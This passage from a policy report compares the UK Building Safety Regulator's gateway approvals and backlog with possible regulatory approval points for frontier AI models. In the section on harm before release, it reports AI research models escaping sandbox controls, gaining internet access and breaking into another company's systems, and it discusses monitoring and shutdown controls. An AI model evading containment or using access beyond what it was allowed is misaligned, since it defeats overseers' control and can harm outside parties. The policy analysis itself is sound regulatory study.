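According to the Building Safety Regulator's *Building Assessment Certificates for higher-risk buildings*, a fire safety specialist, a structural assessor and an official who leads the assessment then read the safety case report. They work mainly from the documents and visit the building only if they think it necessary. They check whether the accountable persons are meeting their legal duties, above all the duty to take all reasonable steps to manage the risks. What counts as reasonable varies from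 building to building. The process usually takes at least six months.

If the BSR is not satisfied, it must refuse the certificate, although it can first give the association time to correct a problem that is quick to fix. It may take enforcement action after a refusal. But a refusal does not make it illegal to live in the building, and the BSR says it does not necessarily mean the building is unsafe.

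| | Gateway 2 | Gateway 3 | Building assessment certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | Before construction | Before occupation | During occupation, when the BSR directs |
| Applicant | Client | Client | Principal accountable person |
| Main test | The planned work complies with building regulations | The finished work complies with building regulations | The accountable persons are meeting their safety duties |
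| Time to decide | 12 weeks for a new building | 8 weeks | Usually at least 6 months |
| Safety case report | Not required | Not required | Required |
| Effect of refusal | Work cannot start | New homes stay empty | Residents can stay, and the BSR may take enforcement action |

The association might wait years for its assessment. In 2024/25, the BSR directed more than 1,400 principal accountable persons to apply, starting with groups such as the tallest blocks and those with the most dangerous type of cladding. It issued the first certificate in January 2025 and aimed to reassess each building about every five years.

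ECA's *Building Safety Regulator updates approach to higher-risk building assessments* (2026) reports that the BSR announced a more selective approach on 9 July 2026. The BSR plans to focus first on organisations responsible for several buildings and to intervene elsewhere when it has reason to suspect a problem. Until the new system is ready, it will call in new applications only where necessary, according to Propertymark's *Higher-risk building reforms aim to make safety processes more proportionate*. The law firm Mills & Reeve points out that accountable persons' legal duties have not changed. The association must therefore still write its safety case, though the BSR may not read it for a long time.

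### Two questions that an AI regime might merge

The building regime partly connects gateway approval to the safety case. In its factsheet *Building control regime for higher-risk buildings*, the government told duty holders not to treat compliance with building regulations as a "tick-box exercise". The developer has to explain its reasoning at gateway 2, and the association will use the information it receives at gateway 3 when it writes the safety case.

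At gateways 2 and 3, the BSR checks a building against requirements the government has already set, whereas in the later assessment it judges whether the people running the building have understood its particular dangers and done enough about them.

Buhl and colleagues want an AI developer to finish its safety case before deploying a model. If the law made that safety case the test at each approval point, the developer could not proceed until the regulator had answered a more open-ended question than whether known requirements were met. The Building Safety Regulator (BSR) never has to answer such a question before a project can proceed. Its experience at gateways 2 and 3 can show how well a regulator enforces known requirements against a deadline, but it provides little evidence about whether a regulator could decide on a safety case in the same way.

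There is good reason to merge the two in AI, because frontier models have no established technical requirements equivalent to building regulations, and a regulator would have little to check a model against. A safety case can also reveal dangers that a required test misses, such as the combustible core of Grenfell's cladding panels.

But a merged test would be harder to administer. The BSR usually needs at least six months to assess a building that already exists, even though engineers have long studied the main dangers, fire and collapse. An AI developer would struggle to predict what would satisfy the regulator, and a tribunal would struggle to judge whether a refusal was reasonable.

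An AI law could instead keep the questions apart. Before release, the regulator would check a short list of specific requirements, such as whether the developer had run certain tests and protected the model against theft, and it would examine the full safety case once the model was in use. That order is tolerable for the tower in Leeds because the BSR checks the building against detailed regulations before the tenants move in. A model that had passed only a short list of checks could do serious harm before anyone examined its safety case, and if the developer had published the weights, the regulator could not get them back.

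## How the building gateways have performed since 2023

Hackitt's forecast that stricter early checks would not delay new homes has so far proved wrong. The BSR took over building control for higher-risk buildings on 1 October 2023. Two years later, its median gateway 2 decision took 43 weeks, against legal limits of 12 weeks for a new building and eight for work on an existing one. The BSR has since halved the wait for new buildings, but in autumn 2026 it was still missing both limits.

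### The backlog

Applications arrived steadily until early 2024, when they surged because the transitional arrangements for older projects were ending. One private inspection firm collapsed in May 2024, and another failed to register with the Building Safety Regulator (BSR). The BSR inherited 50 unfinished buildings and could not access years of construction records. In September 2025, it told a House of Lords committee in written evidence that it had let work on these buildings continue at the builders' own risk and had sometimes run gateways 2 and 3 at the same time.

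The BSR had also expected outside experts to do more than three quarters of the work, but its own staff ended up doing most of it. For each application it assembled a team, typically a building inspector from a council or private firm, a fire safety officer from the fire service and a structural engineer. Teams took five to six weeks on average to meet for the first time, which used up almost half the time allowed for a decision on a new building and most of the time allowed for a decision on repairs.

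Andy Roe, a former head of the London Fire Brigade, became the regulator's chair in July 2025. That October, he told the Lords Industry and Regulators Committee that the process had been designed in good faith but did not work, and compared it to running a football team without choosing the players. According to the committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2025), the median wait in London was 48 weeks, and a backlog of 91 cases held up about 33,000 homes. Roe expected to clear nearly all of it by Christmas. Eight long-running cases were still open the following May.

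At the end of August 2025, the queue of live applications for new buildings covered 36,929 homes, only about 2.5% of the 1.5 million the government wanted in that parliament. The queue affected London most because most of the towers are built there.

### The Innovation Unit

In August 2025 the BSR set up an Innovation Unit with its own inspectors, fire engineers and structural engineers. The unit started with new buildings. The BSR also began sending batches of other applications to large engineering firms, which assess them before the BSR makes the decision.

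Housing Today (2026) reported that over a year the median approval time for new buildings fell from 43 weeks to 22, and the approval rate rose from 39% to 92%. The median time for external wall repairs fell less, from 43 weeks to 33, while their approval rate rose from 47% to 89%.

The Building Safety Regulator (BSR) made 403 decisions at gateway 2 in the 12 weeks to 1 November 2026 and approved 370 of them, or 92%, according to its *Building control approval application data* (2026).

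| Type of work | Decisions | Approved | Approval rate | Median time | Legal limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New buildings and conversions | 42 | 40 | 95% | 20 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Repairs to external walls | 122 | 113 | 93% | 32 weeks | 8 weeks |
| Internal refurbishment | 218 | 199 | 91% | 30 weeks | 8 weeks |
| NHS buildings | 21 | 18 | 86% | 20 weeks | 8 or 12 weeks |

More than half the decisions concerned refurbishment inside existing buildings, and only about a tenth concerned new ones. The overall approval rate of 92% is therefore weak evidence about new towers. Their approval rate was 95%, but two more refusals would have cut it to 90%.

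The median approval times can also mislead. Since early 2026 the BSR has tracked its most difficult new-build cases separately, and in June their median approval time was 32 weeks. For external walls, the BSR points out that old applications inflate the median and that applications submitted in 2026 took only 22 to 26 weeks. But that figure covers only applications the BSR had already decided, so it leaves out the slowest ones.

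### What the approval rate leaves out

The BSR calculates its approval rate from the applications it approves or rejects. It leaves out invalid applications, which lack something the law requires, and applications the client withdraws. The Building Safety Regulator's (2026) full tables for April to June show how much these exclusions affect the rate.

In those 12 weeks the BSR approved 33 applications for new buildings and rejected four, an approval rate of 89%. Another 11 applications were invalid and clients withdrew six. Counting those 17 as failures lowers the rate to 61%. The gap between the two rates was much wider for work inside existing buildings. The BSR approved 73% of the 237 applications it decided, but another 299 were invalid or withdrawn, and counting those as failures lowers the rate to about a third.

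Both ways of counting are valid. The lower rate may include the same project first as a failure and later as a success, because a client can correct an invalid application and resubmit it. The higher rate is a fair measure of how many designs pass once the BSR has assessed them, but a poor guide to whether an applicant will succeed at the first attempt. It can also rise simply because the BSR turns away more weak applications before assessing them. The BSR introduced "enhanced validation" in autumn 2026, which might explain part of the latest improvement. The BSR's November summary does not give the number of invalid applications at gateway 2.

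### A queue calculation

On 28 June 2026 the BSR had 1,505 live applications at gateway 2. In the previous 12 weeks 705 had arrived, or about 59 a week. If the number of live applications stays about the same, dividing it by the number that arrive each week gives the average time an application spends at gateway 2, here roughly 26 weeks.

The calculation assumes that as many applications leave as arrive, which was nearly true in this period, when 729 left. The 26 weeks is the average time to any outcome, including withdrawal, so an applicant who wins approval may wait longer.

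The BSR made a similar calculation for work inside existing buildings. About 43 applications arrived each week and the median approval took 28 weeks, so it expected 1,200 to 1,250 live cases, but it had only 952. The 299 applications that left without a decision probably explain part of the difference, because many of them would have left in under 28 weeks.

The queue for new buildings, which had been steady, grew from 138 live cases in June to 183 at the start of November. Developers hurried to apply before the building safety levy took effect on 1 October, and the BSR received 64 applications in September and six in October. It had decided 42 cases in the previous 12 weeks, and at that pace it would need a year to decide all 183. If about a third of the cases leaving the queue were again invalid or withdrawn, clearing it would still take about 36 weeks. A developer who applied in late September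 is near the back of the queue and will probably wait longer than the published median of 20 weeks unless the unit speeds up.

### Gateway 3

By November 2026 no new building had passed gateway 2 and then reached gateway 3, so the gateway 3 record consists mainly of refurbishments, along with projects inherited from private inspectors. By the end of June the BSR had decided 124 refurbishment applications and approved 86% of them. The median decision took 16 weeks, twice the legal limit of eight, and the fastest took exactly eight.

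In the 12 weeks to 1 November, the median approval took 21 weeks. The BSR reported 42 decisions, of which 31 were approvals and 11 were invalid applications. It counted the invalid applications as decisions, which it does not do at gateway 2. Under the gateway 2 method, it approved all 31 applications it assessed.

Delay at gateway 3 costs a developer more than delay at earlier gateways, because the developer has already paid for the building and cannot let anyone live in it. In *House of Lords Committee publishes report on better regulation for high-risk buildings* (2025), David Parry of the Chartered Institute of Building, a professional body, warned that finished homes could stand empty for long periods. Almost 25,000 homes that passed gateway 2 are now under construction. Inside Housing's *How building safety managers can navigate Gateway 3 smoothly* predicts that approval will depend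 heavily on how well organisations have kept their records.

### Cladding repairs

Slow approval of repairs directly endangers residents who, unlike the buyers of an unbuilt flat, are already living in a block with dangerous cladding. One leaseholder told the Lords committee that people in her building had "quite simply had enough". Surveyors had found in 2019 that the block needed work, and its application was then delayed.

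The BSR started 2026 with 42 external repair applications left over from 2024. By November it had reduced that number to five, but the typical repair still took four times as long to approve as the law allows.

*Cladding remediation backlog increases 12% as approvals slow* (Loc, 2026) reports that the number of blocks monitored for possible cladding work rose by 12% between January and October 2026, to 4,697. The BSR's approvals became faster over the same period, so they are unlikely to explain the increase. The total can also grow when inspectors find additional dangerous blocks. But owners still have to wait for the BSR's approval before starting work on these blocks.

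### Why decisions took so long

Poor applications caused some of the delay. By September 2025, 40% of applications at gateway 2 had failed the first check, often because they lacked basic information that the law requires. Others contained serious design faults. Some applicants could not show how their building would avoid collapse, and some submitted computer models in which the ventilation pumped smoke into the fire exits. Each request for further information could add several weeks.

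Applicants also had reason to be confused. The detailed regulations came about a year late, which delayed the guidance on how to apply. Building regulations mostly set outcomes and leave the designer to choose a method, so specialists can disagree about whether a design complies. Roe said that two good structural engineers would reach the same outcome by different routes, and developers complained of contradictory decisions on similar projects. Parry reports that some applications contained the right information but signposted it too poorly for case officers to find.

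Specialists were scarce as well. Britain had about 650 building inspectors qualified for the most complex buildings, and some 200 of them worked in management. The BSR warned that higher pay would draw inspectors away from councils and fire services without adding to the total. It had also underestimated how many people would apply to do work inside existing buildings, and these smaller jobs needed the same experts as new towers.

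The BSR's own procedures made this worse. Staff often tracked cases in spreadsheets and shared folders. Teams exchanged letters with applicants, though Roe thought one meeting could often have replaced four weeks of correspondence.

For new buildings, procedure was probably the largest cause of delay. Approval times nearly halved within a year of the BSR taking control of its own teams, although the technical standards were largely the same as before the Building Safety Act and inspectors were still in short supply. Better applications must account for some of the gain, because the industry published extensive guidance in July 2025, just before the unit opened, and the BSR's data suggest that well-prepared applications move about 50% faster than poor ones.

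The shortage of specialists seems to matter more for repairs and refurbishments, which are far more numerous and still take much longer to approve. The BSR had 335 people working on building control applications in the last week of June 2026, about two thirds of them from outside organisations.

### Whether buildings are safer

The rise in the approval rate from 39% to 92% could mean that developers now design safer buildings, that the regulator helps applicants more, or that the regulator has become easier to satisfy. The published figures alone are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

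The best numerical evidence of safer design comes from gateway 1. The regulator objected to 57% of the planning applications it saw in 2022, 35% in 2023 and 17% in 2024. Many of the early objections concerned towers with a single staircase that connected too directly to places where fires start, such as covered car parks and refuse stores. Designers have since changed their plans, but the regulator partly credits new national guidance that tall blocks should have at least two staircases. That guidance would have changed designs even without a gateway.

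At the other end of the process, the BSR describes a newly finished block that it inherited from the old system. A fire engineer from the London Fire Brigade inspected it shortly before residents were due to move in and found multiple failures in the fire safety systems. The BSR withheld approval until the developer had fixed them. This is the clearest case of a hard stop protecting people, although it is only one building and the regulator chose the example.

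Occupied buildings provide a larger sample. By the end of August 2025 the BSR had assessed 346 applications for building assessment certificates and refused 268, or 77%. Some owners had not properly assessed the risks in their buildings, and a few had not considered structural failure at all. In several cases the BSR and other authorities had to intervene because of serious deficiencies. The refusals show that the assessments find problems. However, the BSR started with the buildings most likely to be dangerous, so the refusal rate may not apply to other buildings. The figures also don't show how many owners later corrected their failures.

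The BSR has promised to publish data on its investigations and enforcement but had not done so by November 2026. The number of deaths will not soon show whether the gateways have made buildings safer, because disasters on the scale of Grenfell are so rare that several years without one would prove little. It would be more useful to count the dangerous designs that applicants corrected at gateway 2, separately from applications with missing paperwork, and to have finished towers independently inspected once some have passed both gateways.

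Any gain also has to be weighed against the harm caused by delay. Roe, who saw people die in overcrowded and badly converted homes when he was a fire chief, told the Lords in June 2026 that being without a home makes no one safer.

### The Lords report and the reforms

In *The Building Safety Regulator* (2025), published on 11 December, the Lords committee supported the creation of the regulator but found the delays unacceptable. According to The Construction Index's *building safety regulator delays unacceptable says lords committee*, the committee's recommendations included more money to train inspectors and, for smaller works, a simpler process or exemption from the regulator's process.

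Baroness Taylor, who chaired the inquiry, later summarised its view of gateway 2 in a speech published in Westminster Brief's *The Building Safety Regulator* (2026). The committee agreed that developers must no longer be able to change critical features after construction has begun, but it thought the BSR had overcorrected by demanding too much design detail before work could start. It preferred to let construction begin while designers finished the parts that do not affect safety.

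Ministers separated the BSR from the Health and Safety Executive in January 2026 because they wanted leaders whose only concern was building safety. The staff transferred in June. Some witnesses had told the committee it was a bad time to reorganise a regulator already struggling with its workload. The published figures improved through the year, but the Innovation Unit had opened before the move, so the improvement is weak evidence that the new structure helped.

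The separate body is meant to be a step towards a single construction regulator. According to the UK government's *Progress report September 2026* (2026), ministers plan to build that regulator around the BSR but still need Parliament to pass a law. They rejected the Grenfell Tower Inquiry's proposal that the new regulator should certify construction products itself, because it would then be overseeing its own certificates.

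On 7 December 2026 the government opened an independent review of the whole regime under Professor Jennifer Rubin. EconoTimes' *UK Opens Building Safety Review as Housing Delivery Faces Scrutiny* (2026) reports that it will cover the gateways, the definition of a higher-risk building and whether the costs are proportionate to the risks. Rubin will publish interim findings in spring 2027 and a final report by September. The Building Safety Act required such a review, as Business Quarter's *Government launches independent review of building safety* (2026) explains, so the announcement does not mean ministers have decided to weaken the gateways.

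The review comes more than three years after the BSR began approving buildings. Baroness Harding, a member of the Lords committee, thinks a government review within the first 12 months would have found the same faults, because most people in the industry already knew what was wrong. In a debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Grand Committee* (2026), she asked for such a review within a year of the single regulator's launch. She also argued that good intentions with too few resources can do more harm than doing nothing. A country that plans to license AI models could write an early review into the law and recruit the reviewers before applications become compulsory.

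### How a queue of AI models would differ

An AI regulator would receive far fewer applications than the BSR, which received 705 in 12 weeks. If five developers each submitted a new frontier model every 13 weeks, the regulator would receive 20 applications a year. If each review took 22 weeks, as reviews of new buildings did in summer 2026, eight or nine models would be under review at any time. With 12-week reviews, there would be four or five.

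If an AI developer finished a new model every three months, a 12-week review would let it release each model about a week before the next was ready to submit, whereas a 22-week review would end nine weeks after the next model was ready. The developer might then withdraw the older application, wasting the months reviewers had spent on it. Property developers rarely have this problem because they don't produce a better design for the same site every three months. If the AI developer finished a new model every six weeks, two would be under review at once even if the regulator always met a 12-week limit.

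With few cases, an AI regulator would also find it harder to get faster with practice. The BSR can bundle similar applications, give the towers in one development to the same staff and publish guidance on common mistakes. An AI regulator could reuse some work, such as its assessment of how a developer protects its computers from theft. It would have less to reuse when a model had a new capability, which is when review would matter most. The closest parallel in the BSR's record may be its complex new-build cases. There were only 13 in June 2026, and their median approval time was 10 weeks longer than for other new buildings.

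The shortage of reviewers would probably be worse too. The BSR could at least draw on inspectors who had checked tall buildings for years under the old system. No comparable profession exists for frontier models, and many of the people who understand them best work for the developers. If a regulator had only a handful of specialists in, say, biological weapons risks, one resignation could hold up every application. Experts borrowed from developers would fill the gap, but they would be reviewing models made by their employers or by rivals.

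Experience with cladding suggests that safety fixes should have a faster route than new models. A developer that finds a dangerous flaw in a model already in use will want to replace it quickly. If the corrected version had to wait 22 weeks for approval, the public could still be using the flawed one, unless the regulator could order the developer to withdraw it.

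## Where approval points could fall in the development of a model

The second and third building gateways fall at natural breaks in a project, before construction starts and before anyone moves in. Frontier model development has no such clear breaks, but a law could still require a regulator's consent before a large training run, before the developer's staff start using the model, and before release.

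### Before a large training run

Before training, the regulator would have only a plan to review. The developer could describe how much computing power it meant to use, who could get into the data centre, and how it would monitor the model and stop it if necessary. It could also forecast the model's abilities, but nobody could test them because the model would not exist yet.

The BSR also decides from documents at gateway 2. However, a structural engineer can calculate from drawings whether a tower will stand up, whereas nobody can calculate from a training plan whether the finished model will be able to break into a power company's network. The regulator would therefore have little basis for refusing a run because of what the model might become, unless the developer's own forecast was alarming. It could refuse because thieves could easily get into the data centre, or because the developer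 had no reliable way to halt the training. It could also allow the run up to a certain size and require fresh consent to continue, much as the BSR can approve a tower's foundations before it has seen full plans for the upper floors.

### Before internal use

By this point the developer has tested the model in isolation, so the regulator would have results to examine, but it would know less about how the model behaves in ordinary work. For example, OpenAI's staff discovered some failures of the company's model for long tasks only by using it.

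A law would have to define where testing ends and use begins, and OpenAI already draws a workable line. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides the handling of a model into research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research the model stays in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. Internal deployment begins when staff use it for real work outside the sandbox, according to a Japanese news report (日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026). The model can then reach the internet and the company's internal messages, source code and infrastructure, which OpenAI regards as a major change in risk. A regulator could refuse all or part of that access. For example, it might let staff use the model for office work but keep the model away from the code that trains the next one.

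In building regulation, the nearest equivalent to a developer's internal use of a model is the partial completion certificate, which allows tenants to move into part of a building before the rest is finished. Those tenants are the people most at risk if the builder has made a mistake, whereas internal use of a model could also harm people who have no connection with the developer.

Internal use is difficult to police because outsiders cannot easily tell whether a developer's staff have started using a model, whereas they can see when people are living in an unapproved tower. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for approving frontier models, lists unsanctioned internal deployment among the main obstacles to its scheme.

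### Before release

A regulator would know most about a model at an approval point before public release. OpenAI, for example, runs more safety tests at this stage, has outsiders test its most capable models, and looks again at the alerts its monitoring raised while staff were using the model.

This approval point resembles gateway 3. The BSR must either issue a completion certificate or reject the application, but a developer can limit a model's release. OpenAI offers some of its models' strongest abilities in cyber defence and the life sciences only to specialists it has vetted. A regulator could similarly approve a model for a limited group of users, or approve access over the internet but refuse an open-weight release. It would have good reason to demand more evidence for an open-weight release, since nobody can recall published weights.

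Third Way, an American think tank, proposed in 2026 that government vet models before release. A regulator that reviewed only finished models would have fewer decisions to make. But this would be like keeping gateway 3 and dropping gateway 2, and developers would still make their own decisions about training and internal use.

### Harm before release

The dangers that the gateways are meant to control mostly begin when people move into a building. Builders and passers-by can be hurt during construction, but other laws deal with that. The BSR's slow decisions on new towers cost money and delayed homes, but they did not leave anyone living in an unsafe building that the regulator had yet to check.

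Safety incidents can occur while a model is still in training. On 20 September 2026, a research model that OpenAI was training gained limited access to the internet, although it was supposed to work offline. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the company took two and a half hours to stop the run. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated and added more barriers.

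OpenAI's safety case for this training assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models after agent bypasses internet* (2026). Only the second assumption was correct. A regulator who read the safety case before the run might have asked for an independent test of the barrier, but might equally have accepted the company's word.

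A more serious incident occurred two months earlier, in July. During an internal test, OpenAI's models evaded the controls meant to keep them offline and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, another AI company. A research model that OpenAI did not plan to release was mainly responsible, so an approval point before release would never have applied to it. OpenAI later halted some training for two weeks. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company also moved resources to safety work.

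Research can be riskier than public use in some ways. Models in training have not finished their safety training, and they perform huge numbers of actions that no person checks individually. Researchers also run models in larger groups than the public does. For example, OpenAI set 10,000 AI agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question in mathematics.

For training, the conditions attached to an approval may matter more than the decision to approve. A regulator that takes weeks over an application cannot intervene in an incident that unfolds in minutes, but it could refuse to allow a run unless the developer had monitoring and a tested way to stop the model. OpenAI now has a central control that cuts off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It also stops a job automatically, without waiting for a person's decision, if monitoring detects that the model has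 reached the internet.

### What aircraft certification adds

*Certified Safe* bases its procedure on how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies types of aircraft. A developer that planned to use more than a set amount of computing power would need a Training Authorization before training began. Its application would describe the model, the timetable and the expected growth in the model's abilities, and the regulator would verify that agreed safety and security measures were in place.

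During training, the regulator would monitor the process and write a list of requirements specific to the model, while the developer planned experiments to show that the model met each one. After training, the developer would run the experiments and the regulator would check the results. If the model passed, the regulator would issue a "deployment card" specifying how the developer could lawfully use the model and which safety measures had to continue.

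The building regime has no equivalent of this list, because building regulations exist before the architect starts work. Writing the requirements during training would let the regulator respond to what it learned about the model, and some of the work would be finished before the developer applied for release. Aircraft certification also suits a product made in many identical copies, because the FAA approves a type once, whereas the BSR has to approve each tower.

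But the regulator would still have to decide what to put on the list. *Certified Safe* concedes that requirements both specific and complete would be hard to write, and that experiments to test them reliably would be hard to design. Aviation regulators have had decades of accident investigations to learn from. The proposal cites their success, with only two deaths in American commercial aviation between 2010 and the proposal's publication. That figure excludes the two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, an aircraft the FAA had certified, which killed 346 people in Indonesia and Ethiopia in 2018 and 2019.

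### What medicines approval adds

American medicines law also began with a disaster. In 1937 a company sold a liquid medicine, widely given to children with sore throats, that it had tested only for flavour, appearance and smell. The medicine contained a poison used in antifreeze and killed more than 100 people. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to submit evidence of safety to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A new drug could then be sold unless the FDA objected within 60 days, a limit Congress later extended to 180. Under the building rules, by contrast, an application that the BSR fails to decide eventually counts as rejected.

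Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, define approval regulation as a system in which a regulator makes a company test its product and uses the results to decide what the company may do next. They stress that the tests and the regulator's power to refuse approval reinforce each other. A company follows the regulator's testing requirements carefully because it cannot sell its product otherwise.

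A drug company tests a new molecule on animals, then usually on a few healthy people, then on larger groups of patients, and the regulator reviews the results roughly as they come in. After approval, the regulator can require further trials or take the drug off the market. The building regime has little of this gradual exposure, because the BSR cannot test a tower's fire safety by exposing a small group of residents to the risk first. An AI regulator could let a developer offer a model to a few hundred users, study what happened and then allow a few thousand more.

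Such trials work best for harms that are fairly common and affect only the participants. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none suffers liver failure, a statistician can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about one in 1,000. Buhl and colleagues' example of an AI safety case uses a target of less than a one in ten million chance of catastrophe per year. A developer would need about 30 million years of operation without a catastrophe to support that figure with the same confidence. The developer could run many copies at once, but one hidden flaw could affect them all, so their records would not be independent.

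Carpenter and Ezell identify other weak points in the analogy. A regulator would struggle to define the product, since a model, unlike a molecule, has no fixed identity. The regulator would also face dangers whose probability nobody can estimate, whereas drug regulators know to look for harms such as liver damage. Harm might also spread from one person or system to others, and several companies may share the work of building and running a model.

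Most of these problems also weaken the comparison with buildings, because the BSR deals with towers that stay in one place, that their builders cannot hide, and whose main dangers engineers understand. The medicines literature is therefore a reason for caution about approval in general, rather than a reason to prefer the building version.

Drug regulation also offers one reason for optimism. Drug companies make much of their money from new products, so even a profitable firm wants to stay on good terms with the regulator that will judge its next application. That incentive should be strong for an AI developer that releases a new model every few months. It might weaken if the developer thought its next model would put it permanently ahead of its rivals.

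### Why a company's own review is not a hard stop

OpenAI's three stages look rather like gateways. A model and its safeguards must pass a review before the model can move from research to staff use, and again before it can move from staff use to release. An internal Safety Advisory Group can examine these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

The advantages of these reviews are that the reviewers can see the company's data and act within hours. Their most important difference from the building gateways is in how they are enforced. A developer that starts building a tower without the BSR's approval commits a crime, whereas OpenAI's managers would be breaking a company rule if they released a model before its review was finished. OpenAI also writes the standard, judges whether it has met it and decides when an exception is justified. In September it chose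 both when to stop training and what had to happen before training could resume. It seems to have acted responsibly, but a company with less money or a closer rival might have decided differently.

Outside evaluators could make a company's review more credible. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he would give some evaluators "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot scheme looked much more restrictive. Even evaluators with full access could only report their findings unless the law gave someone the power to act on them.

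OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published a week after the September incident, states that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier run of reinforcement learning continues. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task.) The company treats full safety cases as a long-term goal because each new level of ability brings complications not found in aircraft and nuclear plants. OpenAI plans to develop voluntary frontier standards with other companies without waiting for legislation, whether or not governments support the effort.

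### Amodei's proposals

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants the law to go further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects a general pause in AI development as infeasible and undesirable, but argues that developers need to slow down enough to proceed safely. *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter article about the essay, summarises most of the proposed legal scheme. Developers would assess the risks of each frontier model when training or internal use began. Government agencies, or testers licensed by them, would examine the models, and outside evaluators would work inside the companies, as bank examiners do in banks. The government could block a release or even an internal training run.

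Parekh calls this close to a licence to train, but it may still fall short of a hard stop, depending on how the law is drafted. A builder must wait for the BSR's approval, whereas a power to block might let a training run go ahead unless an official blocked it in time. Under that kind of law, an understaffed agency would approve models by default.

Amodei also proposes that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days after training ends before using a new model in their own AI research. The aim is to prevent models from speeding up the creation of their successors beyond anyone's control. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version. The building regime has no comparable restriction on one particular use, because buildings play no part in designing later buildings.

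The wait ends after the set number of days whether or not anyone is satisfied that the model is safe. A regulator could use the time for a review, and 60 to 90 days is close to the 8 to 12 weeks the BSR has for its gateway decisions. But if an AI regulator overran its limit, as the BSR has, the wait would end before the regulator had decided, unless the law extended the wait until the decision was made.

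*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the effect of a waiting period using a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that model, a 60-day wait delays superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delays it by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. The exact figures depend on a speculative forecast, but the reasoning applies to any approval point that leaves the previous AI model in use.

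Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks the proposals are a step in the right direction but do not go far enough. He expects that making the risk very small will take many years of slower development and probably an international agreement, since the American lead over China is much shorter than that. If he is right, a regulator could face years in which no developer could show that its most advanced models were safe. The regulator would have to keep refusing approval or lower its standard. The BSR has never had to make that choice, because engineers already know how to build a safe tower.

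Another option is to license AI companies, as the campaign group ControlAI proposes, although the building regime does not license builders. A regulator can withdraw a licence if the company breaks the conditions, even when it has no application pending.

| | *Certified Safe* | Amodei's proposals | OpenAI's practice | Nearest building approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Regulator's authorisation | Risk assessment, with a government power to block the run | Isolation and monitoring, with formal safety cases still a goal | Gateway 2 |
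| Before internal use | Unlawful unless sanctioned | Risk assessment, then a wait before use in AI research | Company review | Partial completion certificate |
| Before release | Certification against requirements for that model | Testing, with a government power to block release | Company review, with outside tests of the most capable models | Gateway 3 |

### Predicting what a model will be able to do

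Critics of approval before training can point to OpenAI's experience. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach "Critical", the highest level of cyber ability in the company's safety framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating on 1 September, after more tests. With the right tools, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI had to test an actual model repeatedly to establish this, so a regulator reading a plan before training could hardly have been certain of it.

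*Certified Safe* accepts that some abilities appear suddenly, and suggests estimating a model's abilities at checkpoints during training. For example, a developer could predict the model's abilities at the halfway point and then test it. If the model had already passed the level forecast for the end of training, the regulator could require better security before the run continued. The BSR does something similar when it orders a client to report at a certain stage and leave work uncovered for inspection.

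Checkpoints would miss some dangers, because a model can become dangerous between two of them and developers often add important abilities in later training. But they would make the first approval less risky, because the regulator would need to know only that the developer could contain the model until the next test, rather than what the model would become.

### Choosing a trigger

An approval law also has to determine which models it covers. This is easy for buildings, because anyone can measure 18 metres on a drawing and the measurement will mean the same thing in ten years. *Certified Safe* would use the amount of computing power planned for training. A developer also knows this figure in advance, but what it indicates about a model changes over time.

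According to *Certified Safe*, the computing power used to train models had grown more than fourfold a year since 2017, and methods had improved at a similar pace. Suppose better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a quarter each year. A model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train today would take about 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> in two years, and a law with a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> would no longer cover it. Meanwhile, companies with bigger data centres could train models that exceed the threshold but are well behind the frontier. A threshold can also start too high. The American government set one for reporting in 2023, and by mid-2024 no model had crossed it.

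Developers have noticed the problem. OpenAI uses computing thresholds in the framework it wrote to comply with the law, but its Preparedness Framework does not depend on them. Amodei prefers capability thresholds, under which a qualified agency would block models that reached a certain level of ability without matching safety and security. A developer could then continue by making its model safer. But this brings back the difficulty of prediction, because nobody can measure a model's abilities before training it.

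Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, is a possible compromise. Developers can track it during training, and more capable models generally have lower perplexity. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested common limits based partly on it. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think such limits would help, but less than other measures. The figures are hard to compare between companies, don't reflect improvements made after pretraining, and could be gamed by developers. Larsen and colleagues still think a concrete number is harder to game than a promise to write a viable safety case. If they are right, that is a reason not to base approval on safety cases alone.

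A law could use both kinds of trigger. Planned computing power could determine who has to notify the regulator, with a threshold that officials can lower without a new Act of Parliament. Test results could then determine what the regulator allows. Developers of large but harmless models would have to do some paperwork. The law would cover a small but dangerous model only if officials had lowered the threshold far enough, or if the law also required its developer to report worrying test results.

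### Whether approval protects the largest companies

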